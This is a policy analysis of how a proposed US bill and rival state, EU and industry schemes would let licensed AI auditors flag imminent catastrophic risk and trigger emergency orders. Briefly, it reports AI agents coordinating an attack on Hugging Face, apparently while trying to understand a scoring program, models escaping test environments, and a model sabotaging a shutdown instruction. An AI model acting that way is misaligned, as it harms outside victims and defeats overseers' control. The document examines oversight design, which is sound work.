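Under the July bill, people harmed in an AI catastrophe could almost never sue the IVO that had assessed the model. The bill gives the IVO immunity from all claims for loss relating to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", provided it held a licence when it assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

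The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It covers only acts done intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A victim would have to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence. The victim also could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case, even though those documents might contain the only proof.

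Suppose an IVO copies most of its last assessment, misses a failed safeguard, and 60 people die as a result. The IVO would probably lose its licence, but the families could not recover anything from it without showing a wrongful purpose. If the same failure destroyed $2 billion of property and injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied. The IVO section prohibits knowing misrepresentation, but its fines apply only to developers.

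There is a good argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. An auditor that earns $20 million a year could not pay a $2 billion judgment, and might not find insurance to cover one. Careful organisations would stay out of the market, leaving it to firms with few assets to lose. But Congress could solve this by capping damages, perhaps at several times the IVO's annual fee, and still let victims of gross negligence recover something. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower protection for auditors who follow established best practices, and warn against creating a liability gap.

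The immunity also seems to protect an IVO that stays silent better than one that reports a danger. If an IVO refers a safe model and the Secretary suspends it, no catastrophic risk has materialised, so the developer's claim for lost sales appears to fall outside the immunity. A developer with sales of $10 million a day would lose $140 million in a two-week suspension. General legal protections for people who report to the government in good faith might well defeat such a claim, but the IVO could have to go to court to find out. An auditor who was unsure about a danger would then have a financial reason to say nothing. Congress could correct this by extending the immunity to referrals made in good faith.

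### California and Illinois

California and Illinois already have laws on AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California statutes shortly before ordering state agencies in September to implement them faster, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets standards for the independence, transparency and integrity of auditors who assess compliance with state law, and creates a state registry for them.

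Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have an annual independent compliance audit starting in 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam.

| Law | What the auditor judges | Main effect | Closest equivalent in the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Safety and risk | Creates a framework for verification organisations | IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Compliance with state law | Registers auditors and sets standards for them | Annual compliance auditor |
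| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Obliges developers to obtain an annual audit | Annual compliance auditor |

The California laws mainly concern who may audit, while the Illinois law requires annual audits, and each state would benefit from adding what the other has. A registry lets developers and the public see who offers audits, but a listing is a much weaker safeguard than a licence that officials can withdraw. An annual requirement achieves little if a developer can satisfy it with an undemanding auditor. Neither kind of compliance audit is designed to catch a danger that appears between audits.

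A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended stronger measures on 18 November. Under its proposals, California would require independent testing, license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also asked the state to consider having officials assign auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own.

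An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could make a large difference to their honesty. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), tested a different system on a random selection of plants. Officials assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

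The researchers changed several things at once, including adding a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Re-measuring a chimney's emissions is also much easier than checking a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, the auditors in Gujarat had the same basic problem as an IVO, and changing who chose and paid them helped fix it.

### Assurance levels

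An independent auditor with little access can't conclude much. The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. The last column, on emergencies, is inferred from what each level involves.

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? | What it could support in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Yes, the best of current practice | A finding of danger that the auditor observed directly |
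| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for leading developers | A finding about internal use or safeguards, and usually a decision to lift an order |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks as a whole, with few assumptions taken on trust | No | A confident conclusion that the danger has passed |
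| AAL-4 | Enough verification to rule out serious deception by the company | No | The same conclusion about a developer that officials distrust |

The lowest level could support even an emergency order because a company has little reason to invent evidence that its own model is dangerous. An auditor who reports a danger therefore needs less protection against being deceived than one who reports safety. For example, an auditor who watches a model escape from a test environment three times does not need to inspect the company's board minutes before signing a finding.

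An AAL-1 audit can still raise a false alarm, because the company might have supplied an old version of the model or the auditor might not know about a safeguard elsewhere in the system. A narrow finding about the tested version and setting would be sound, but a claim about everything the company runs internally would need something closer to AAL-2. The July bill appears to give an IVO enough power to reach AAL-2 if developers comply. If a law required AAL-3 before any order, no order could be issued today, because present methods cannot reach that level.

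Ending an order is harder because the developer then has a strong incentive to make the evidence look good. An AAL-2 audit should usually be enough if the danger came from a specific fault that the auditor can retest, but it would be much less convincing if the developer had already misled an auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI announced on 16 November that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

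Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

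That restriction would be especially harmful in an emergency. If an engineer noticed something alarming and their manager wanted to keep it quiet, the engineer could not discuss it with an Apollo assessor without the company finding out. The July bill would offer more protection by giving IVOs a legal right of access to staff.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be more access than most outside evaluators have had. But a specialist with deep access to one tool could produce a strong finding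 about that tool and would notice a danger elsewhere only by luck.

Anthropic's offer in September of desks, badges and company laptops seemed more generous. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will produce meaningful oversight. That depends heavily on what happens after an evaluator reports findings the company does not want to hear. Anthropic can narrow or end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

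Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reports. METR says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A ban on fees would therefore not have removed the pressure Saurous described, because METR needs developers' cooperation more than their money.

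### What METR could check after Hugging Face

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both the value and the limits of a developer's cooperation. METR counted the agents involved and the messages and files they exchanged, and examined their reasoning as well as their behaviour. Such work requires detailed records of what the agents did, and OpenAI would have held most of them. Nobody outside the company could have reconstructed the agents' message board from public information.

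An investigator who receives such records can check whether they agree with one another and with evidence from the victim's servers, but will find it much harder to tell whether the developer has left anything out. If 50 more agents had taken part and their logs were missing, the remaining records might look complete. There is no sign that this happened, but any gaps in the records would make the investigation's counts incomplete too.

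An investigator also can't learn from the agents' logs what managers knew before 20 July, or whether anyone had ignored an earlier warning. That would require internal messages, interviews with staff and a search of other projects. An auditor would need the same evidence to judge whether the attack was likely to happen again, which would have been the important question for an emergency order once OpenAI had contained the agents.

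METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, presumably based partly on their written reasoning. But a model's stated reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted. More access to OpenAI's offices would not have settled whether METR was right about the motive, although experiments on copies of the model might have helped.

A one-off investigation of a particular group of agents, based largely on the developer's records, looks closest to assurance level AAL-1. The investigation was enough to establish that a serious attack had taken place, but it would have been a weak basis for telling officials that nothing similar was happening elsewhere in the company.

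### Government institutes and resident examiners

Government evaluators do not rely on fees from a developer, but they may need its goodwill to test its models. The UK AI Security Institute chose its own methods for testing GPT-6 Astra and published results that were unflattering to OpenAI, which is good evidence of independence. However, it still depended on OpenAI to provide the model and turn off the safeguards.

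Governments can put pressure on evaluators too. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). (The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.) The request may have an innocent reason, such as faster coordination. But President Trump has dismissed AI's risks, so an official who found an imminent danger would know that the conclusion might be unwelcome. An auditor whose livelihood did not depend on the administration might be more willing to sign such a finding.

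*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document from November 2026, makes a more ambitious proposal to put dedicated teams of federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. Government agencies would first sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The document names no author or issuing organisation, so readers cannot judge what interests lie behind it.

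Such examiners would do better than any existing evaluator on selection, payment and access, and they could hold security clearances. The document limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, which should reduce the risk of political abuse. They would also examine loss of control over agents, because the proposed hazard levels cover it.

Examiners stationed at one company for years can come to see problems the way the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one plant, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. A developer could also offer a talented examiner several times a government salary, so the scheme would need cooling-off rules that are strict enough to be effective but still leave people willing to become examiners.

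Even a good examiner stationed at OpenAI would need an official willing to act on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside AI testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

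### Conflicts, scarcity and entry

Critics object that an auditor can't be independent while the audited company pays it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's own draft bill accepts such payments as long as they are not tied to the outcome, and would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Somebody has to pay, and it seems fairer to charge developers than taxpayers, but developers could pay into a common fund while officials chose the auditors. A developer might reasonably complain about an auditor that lacked the right skills or had ties to a rival, so the law could let it reject one candidate for a stated reason without letting it choose the replacement.

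A shortage of auditors is harder to fix by drafting better rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a certified body of assessors does not yet exist and would take several years to build. California and dozens of countries now want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so demand could grow much faster than the supply of qualified auditors. If officials license weak auditors to fill the gap, the auditors' approvals of developers and referrals to officials will be unreliable.

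The July bill reduces the problem by requiring continuous assessment only from the very largest developers, of which there are probably fewer than a dozen. If ten companies each needed a team of 25, the country would need 250 specialists, which is difficult but not absurd. An IVO could also subcontract part of an assessment, for example by hiring biologists to judge weapons risks, but it would remain responsible for the whole. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

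A cooling-off period that barred everyone who had recently worked for any developer would make the shortage of auditors worse by excluding many of the best candidates. A narrower rule could bar people from auditing a former employer for two years after they leave but let them audit its competitors. Some bias would remain, because someone who left OpenAI on bad terms might still resent it after the two years, and a former Anthropic employee might be too harsh on OpenAI. Disclosing auditors' past employers and including people from different backgrounds on each team should deal with most such cases.

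Strict licensing could also protect the first few auditors from competition. If only three firms were approved, they might charge high prices, and officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a firm they relied on. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned more generally about capture and "regulatory moats" in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. Registration of the kind Anthropic proposes would let new firms enter more easily, but it would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest certifying auditors at several levels and in particular specialities, which would let a small group qualify for cyber evaluations without expertise in biology.

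A common standard would also help new entrants, who could show their competence by meeting it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her plan would also guarantee qualified auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents.

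Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, would avoid relying on private auditors at first. Government examiners would check developers against binding federal standards, and accredited private verifiers would assist only once a robust market existed that could resist capture. This order makes sense for emergency findings, because officials would not have to trust an untested firm with the most serious judgement in the system. But the government would have to hire examiners from the same small pool of experts, and political pressure on federal staff would be a problem from the start.

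The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The office would count the licensed firms, assess their capacity and independence, and look for barriers to entry. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first report would be due by 1 July 2028, probably at least about six months before the largest developers had to retain an IVO. Congress could use that report to decide whether private auditors were ready to make emergency referrals alone, or whether a government examiner should countersign the referrals for the first few years. A countersignature would need a short deadline, perhaps 12 hours, after which the auditor could refer the danger without it.

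## How binding a finding should be and who decides

When a qualified auditor signs a finding of imminent danger, the law could leave the decision to restrict the model entirely to officials, make the finding binding, or press officials to act without forcing them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the auditor to warn the Secretary of Commerce but does not require the Secretary to act.

### Four designs

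Under a purely advisory design, the auditor reports its finding to the developer and perhaps the public, and nobody has to respond. The White House accord seems to work this way. Under mandatory referral, the auditor must send the finding to an authority that can act on it but doesn't have to.

A presumption puts more pressure on the authority, which must impose a restriction by a deadline or explain in writing why it will not. Transport safety has a mild version of this rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. However, the Secretary of Transportation must give a formal written response within 90 days to any recommendation the Board sends the Secretary.

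Under automatic restriction, a finding stops the model without a further decision, and the restriction stays until somebody lifts it. American banking law comes close. A bank's capital absorbs its losses, and the law imposes tighter limits on the bank as that capital shrinks. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. Congress wrote the rule after regulators in the 1980s let many failing savings institutions stay open. But accountants can calculate capital in a fairly standard way, whereas frontier AI has no comparable number. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

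| Design | The auditor is mistaken | The developer has captured the auditor | The official refuses to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Little harm, since nobody has to act | No warning | Nothing happens |
| Mandatory referral | Officials can reject the finding | No referral | Nothing happens, but a record of the warning exists |
| Act or explain | Officials can reject the finding if they can check it in time | No presumption | The official must give reasons that others can challenge |
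| Automatic restriction | A safe model stops until officials intervene | No restriction | The model stops unless the official lifts the restriction |

None of these designs helps against a captured auditor, because they all depend on a finding that such an auditor will not issue. Making findings more binding also gives developers more reason to capture auditors, because they gain far more by preventing a suspension than by preventing criticism in a report.

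The law therefore needs ways to impose restrictions without an auditor's finding. The July bill lets the Secretary issue an order without a referral. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on incidents instead of audits. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could intervene after determining, for example, that a model had sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or that its unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Relying on incidents removes the risk that a developer bribes its auditor, though a developer might conceal an incident. Another weakness is that some of these triggers can be met only after people have died.

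Any rule that makes it harder for officials to ignore a correct warning also makes it harder for them to ignore a wrong one. Officials are also likely to be blamed more for rejecting a correct warning than for acting on a wrong one. If an official rejects a warning and 60 people die, everyone will know who rejected it. If the official suspends a safe model, the loss falls mostly on one company and its customers, who may never be able to prove that the model was safe. Officials who have to answer within two days might therefore approve nearly every finding, which would make a presumption in favor of the auditor's finding work much like automatic restriction.

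Automatic restriction also has a legal problem if the auditor is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because a federal commission kept final authority over it. A court might well object if a private auditor could shut down a model by itself, but it would have less reason to object if an official could overrule the auditor at any moment.

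Of the four options, a duty to act or explain seems best for a private auditor's findings, if the deadline is short and officials have enough technical staff to check them.

### When an auditor must refer

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO must make its referral as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of determining that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets no deadline for making that determination. If an auditor sees signs of an escape on 1 March and, after checking them, reaches its determination on 10 March, a referral on 13 March would be on time. The bill is stricter with developers, whose 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident begin when they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Congress could use the same wording for auditors, so that they could no longer delay a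 referral by calling their conclusions provisional.

The bill also does not specify what a referral must contain, so a single sentence might be enough. That is defensible in an emergency, but the bill should at least require the auditor to follow up with evidence. An IVO that failed to refer could lose its licence but would not be fined. Read literally, the bill requires officials to revoke the licence of any IVO that has failed to comply with its obligations. Revoking a licence because a referral was one hour late would be absurd, so officials would probably overlook minor breaches, and they might then start to overlook some major ones.

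A slower procedure applies when an IVO learns something that undermines its earlier work. The IVO must file a supplemental report if it determines that a favourable assessment is no longer valid, that the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate, or that the developer's account of its response has become inaccurate or materially misleading. If the IVO also sees an imminent catastrophic risk, the deadlines for both procedures run at once.

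| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The IVO refers the imminent risk to the Secretary |
| 8 March | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do |
| 22 March | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 29 March | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

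This exchange suits a problem that needs careful repair, such as a monitoring system that misses certain kinds of misbehaviour. But an IVO that doesn't want to accuse its client of endangering the public could avoid a referral by filing a supplemental report that concludes the problem does not threaten an imminent catastrophe. The Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time as the developer, however, and could disagree.

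The largest gap concerns smaller developers, whose annual auditors have no duty to refer any findings. The developer has 30 days to send the Under Secretary a copy of the audit report. An auditor who found a model attacking outside networks could therefore comply with the bill by describing the attack in a report that officials might not see for a month.

Applying the duty to anyone who audits or evaluates a frontier model would close this gap without making smaller developers pay for continuous assessment. Annual auditors may know too little about a model's dangers to judge catastrophic risk, so the law could require them to refer any reasonable suspicion to officials, who would make that judgement. This would produce more false alarms, but probably not many, since most compliance audits deal with paperwork.

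### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, but must normally first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill does not specify how long this should take, so it could take an afternoon or a week. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act first, but must explain the decision in writing and then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

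A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department is in effect reviewing its own order.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase. Federal procurement rules, which let agencies suspend a contractor on adequate evidence, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. A court might borrow that definition. This standard would suit the first week or two of an emergency, but it is low for taking a major product off the market for 45 days.

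The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order, which is fair because the developer could not otherwise answer the case against it. But the bill makes no exception for classified intelligence or for an employee's confidential warning. If the Secretary relied on an engineer's warning to the auditor, the company could learn who the engineer was. The hearing officer should be able to withhold a name and provide a summary instead.

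To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary needs a final order, based on a full written determination that gives its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the question, a technical assessment using them must come before the order. This gives the department a small incentive not to publish any methods, since the requirement would then not apply. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security at each stage but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

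A final order lasts for up to 90 days, so the first two orders together could restrict a model for 135 days. The Secretary could then renew the final order for further periods of up to 90 days without a new hearing, but each renewal requires a new determination based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and only after deciding on any hearing the developer has requested. If the developer waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order expires. If the decision came a week late, the provisional order would already have expired. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, and could issue a second provisional order covering much the same ground only if the facts had materially changed.

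The rule protects developers from a department that stalls, but it also lets a dangerous model back into use if the hearing officer is slow. A Secretary who wanted to look tough without really restricting a model could exploit it by issuing a provisional order and letting it expire. A better rule would keep the provisional order in force until a few days after the decision, for up to perhaps 60 days. If the decision took longer than that, the developer would win.

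### What the courts can review

A court can block a provisional order only if the developer argues that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge checks that the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

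A developer could therefore spend 45 days under an order without a court considering whether the evidence justified it. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to act before a hearing when the public is in danger. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal officials order an immediate halt to surface mining. But that law let mine operators ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, while an AI developer might wait 30 days. Requiring a preliminary ruling within five days would make the July bill easier to defend and would catch the worst mistakes, such as an order against the wrong version of a model.

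The developer can also apply to the Secretary to rescind the order, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must rescind the order, wholly or partly, once those conditions are met or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it. If a first application fails, the Secretary can summarily reject later ones that present nothing new.

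A company that defies an order faces the daily fines already described, and anyone who wilfully violates one could go to prison for up to 10 years. The government could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, as litigants usually must. The company could not argue that a final order was invalid in these enforcement cases. It would have to obey the order and challenge it separately.

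These rules give the Secretary a great deal of power for the first month and a half and much less afterwards. That seems roughly right for a fast-moving danger, but it depends on the Secretary being honest and willing to act.

### When the Secretary does nothing

An IVO refers a danger to the Secretary "for consideration of an emergency order", but the July text doesn't require the Secretary to consider the referral by any deadline, reply to it, or give reasons for rejecting it. The Secretary does have to justify emergency orders to Congress, by sending a copy of each one within three days and a report on the use of these powers at least every six months. The report must list the orders but need not list referrals that didn't lead to one.

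A lawsuit would probably not force the Secretary to issue an order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can overcome that presumption by writing a clear duty into the law, but the July bill provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order.

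State attorneys general who had opted in to receive referrals could publicly question the Secretary or sue the developer for obstructing its auditor, but they could not suspend the model under the bill.

Officials might also act too readily. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. ARI is an advocacy group that wants clearer rules, so its claim needs some caution, but the June suspension shows that federal officials can already stop models without a law of this kind. Outsiders can hardly judge such decisions without knowing the criteria. The July bill would require officials to use its emergency procedure whenever imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their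 reason for acting.

The Secretary's financial interests may also matter. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, influenced his decisions about a chip buyer suspected of smuggling. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but most frontier developers buy Nvidia's chips. The July bill has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for auditors but none for the official who decides, though general federal ethics law would still apply.

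Congress could solve much of the problem by requiring the Secretary to answer a referral within, for example, 48 hours. The answer could be an order, a request for specific further evidence with a new deadline, or a refusal with reasons. The Secretary should send a copy to the congressional committees that already receive the orders, in classified form if necessary. The committees would then have a record of who refused and when, though a determined Secretary could still decline to act. If the Secretary missed the deadline, a very limited restriction, such as a ban on giving the model to new users, could take effect for a few days.

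### Mine inspectors, workplace inspectors and company auditors

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw people from the affected part of the mine. The inspector doesn't need approval from a judge or a superior. The law defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The operator can ask an independent commission to review the order, but the miners stay out in the meantime. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), a federal appeals court reasoned that an inspector has to act at once, and held that reviewers should uphold his decision unless he abused his discretion.

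Mine inspectors can often rely on an instrument. When methane in a working area of an underground coal mine reaches 1 per cent, federal rules require the operator to switch off electrical equipment and improve the ventilation. At 1.5 per cent, everyone must leave except the people needed to fix the problem. The danger is also in a specific place, so the inspector can close one tunnel and leave the rest of the mine open. An AI auditor, by contrast, may have to infer a danger from simulations, and millions of people may be using the model.

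An Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspector has limited power to stop an imminent danger in a factory. The inspector must tell the workers and the employer about the danger and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. A federal judge can then issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without notifying the employer. The warning is probably enough in many cases, since few employers want to keep a machine running after an inspector has told the staff that it could kill them.

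The workplace law also has a remedy for official inaction. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily or capriciously fails to seek a court order, a worker who might be injured, or the worker's representative, can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to seek one, without having to persuade that judge to close the factory. A similar remedy could work for frontier AI. The people a model might injure would be hard to identify, so Congress could let the state attorneys general who receive a referral bring the case instead. A judge could then order the Secretary to reconsider a refusal that ignored the auditor's evidence.

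Both kinds of inspector work for the government. An IVO works for a client, so it is more like the accounting firm that audits a listed company. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that discovers a possible illegal act must first tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, management fails to fix it, and the failure is serious enough to affect the audit report or make the auditor resign. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive proof that the company has done so, it must send its own report to the commission by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

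The Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the commission had received only a few dozen of these reports in more than seven years, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The small number may partly reflect success, because the procedure stops as soon as management corrects the problem, but auditors may also avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to report a client. An IVO could do the same under the July bill, because its duty depends on its own determination.

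Section 10A bars private parties from suing an accounting firm over what it says in a report of this kind. The July bill lacks this protection. An IVO's immunity seems to cover losses from a catastrophe but not a developer's losses from a mistaken referral. Congress could copy Section 10A's rule almost word for word.

An IVO with a mine inspector's power would hold public authority while being paid by a private client, which seems unwise even apart from the constitutional problem. A federal examiner stationed at a developer would be a better candidate. Congress could let the examiner halt one training run or disconnect one group of agents for 24 hours while the Secretary considered broader action. Such an order on the first day of the Hugging Face attack in July might have prevented most of it.

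### Qualified alerts in the European Union

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can warn the European Commission about a general-purpose AI model by issuing a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for the Act's strictest category, models with systemic risk. Each alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the provider (the EU's term that covers developers).

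The Commission can then investigate through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. Although Article 93 measures are framed as requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

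Of the four designs, a qualified alert is closest to advice with a formal place in the procedure. The panel "may" send one and the Commission "may" act on it, and Article 90 sets no deadline for either. The low standard of evidence makes sense because an alert leads first to an investigation. Because an IVO's referral can lead straight to an order, the July bill sets a much higher standard and requires the IVO to determine that the danger exists.

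The panel is probably more independent than an IVO but less well informed. Its members must be independent of AI providers and do not depend on one company for their fees. But they do not work inside a developer, so they would learn of a problem from research, press reports or information that the Commission requests for them. They would have had little chance of noticing the agents' message board in July.

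These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is very little experience to learn from. The Act does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so the public might not know about one that led to a quiet correction. The European procedure seems well suited to a danger that develops over months, such as a released model that turns out to help with weapons. For a danger that develops within hours, the Commission would need a faster procedure than document requests, evaluation and dialogue.

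### Rival triggers in late 2026

Several proposals appeared in the autumn of 2026, and they differ on who should make the final decision. Anthropic's draft bill leaves it to a judge. An outside evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA, which cites Politico. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, and no other federal body could suspend it.

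The evaluator's reporting deadline starts running even later under this draft than under the July bill. If the evaluator sees the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment, the report might not be due until three days after the assessment ends. But the duty would apply to more developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or their yearly AI research spending is above $1 billion. Many of these developers would be too small to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

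Adding a judge reduces false alarms but also stops some justified orders. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor, the Secretary and the judge decide independently, and that each would act on 80 per cent of the real dangers that reach them and 20 per cent of the false ones. With only the auditor and the Secretary, 64 per cent of real dangers and 4 per cent of false ones lead to an order. With the judge as well, the figures fall to 51.2 per cent and 0.8 per cent. A judge who saw only the department's evidence would tend to repeat its mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

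A judge also can't act if the Secretary never brings a case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems fair about the proposal's emergency power, though a judge's involvement would protect better against a politically motivated shutdown.

California's recommendations would let officials act first and have a court review the decision afterwards. They come from a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, dated 16 November, which Governor Newsom's office presented two days later. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency) says officials could halt a model immediately if they had "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could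 immediately seek a temporary injunction in court. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

"Compelling evidence" sounds stricter than the July bill's "adequate evidence", though nobody has defined it yet. The second part of the trigger may be broader than anything in the federal bill, because a serious risk of losing control need not be imminent or threaten a particular number of deaths. Agents that escaped from a test and hurt nobody might qualify. Licensed auditors would send their unredacted results to state regulators, but officials would decide. None of this is binding until the legislature passes a law.

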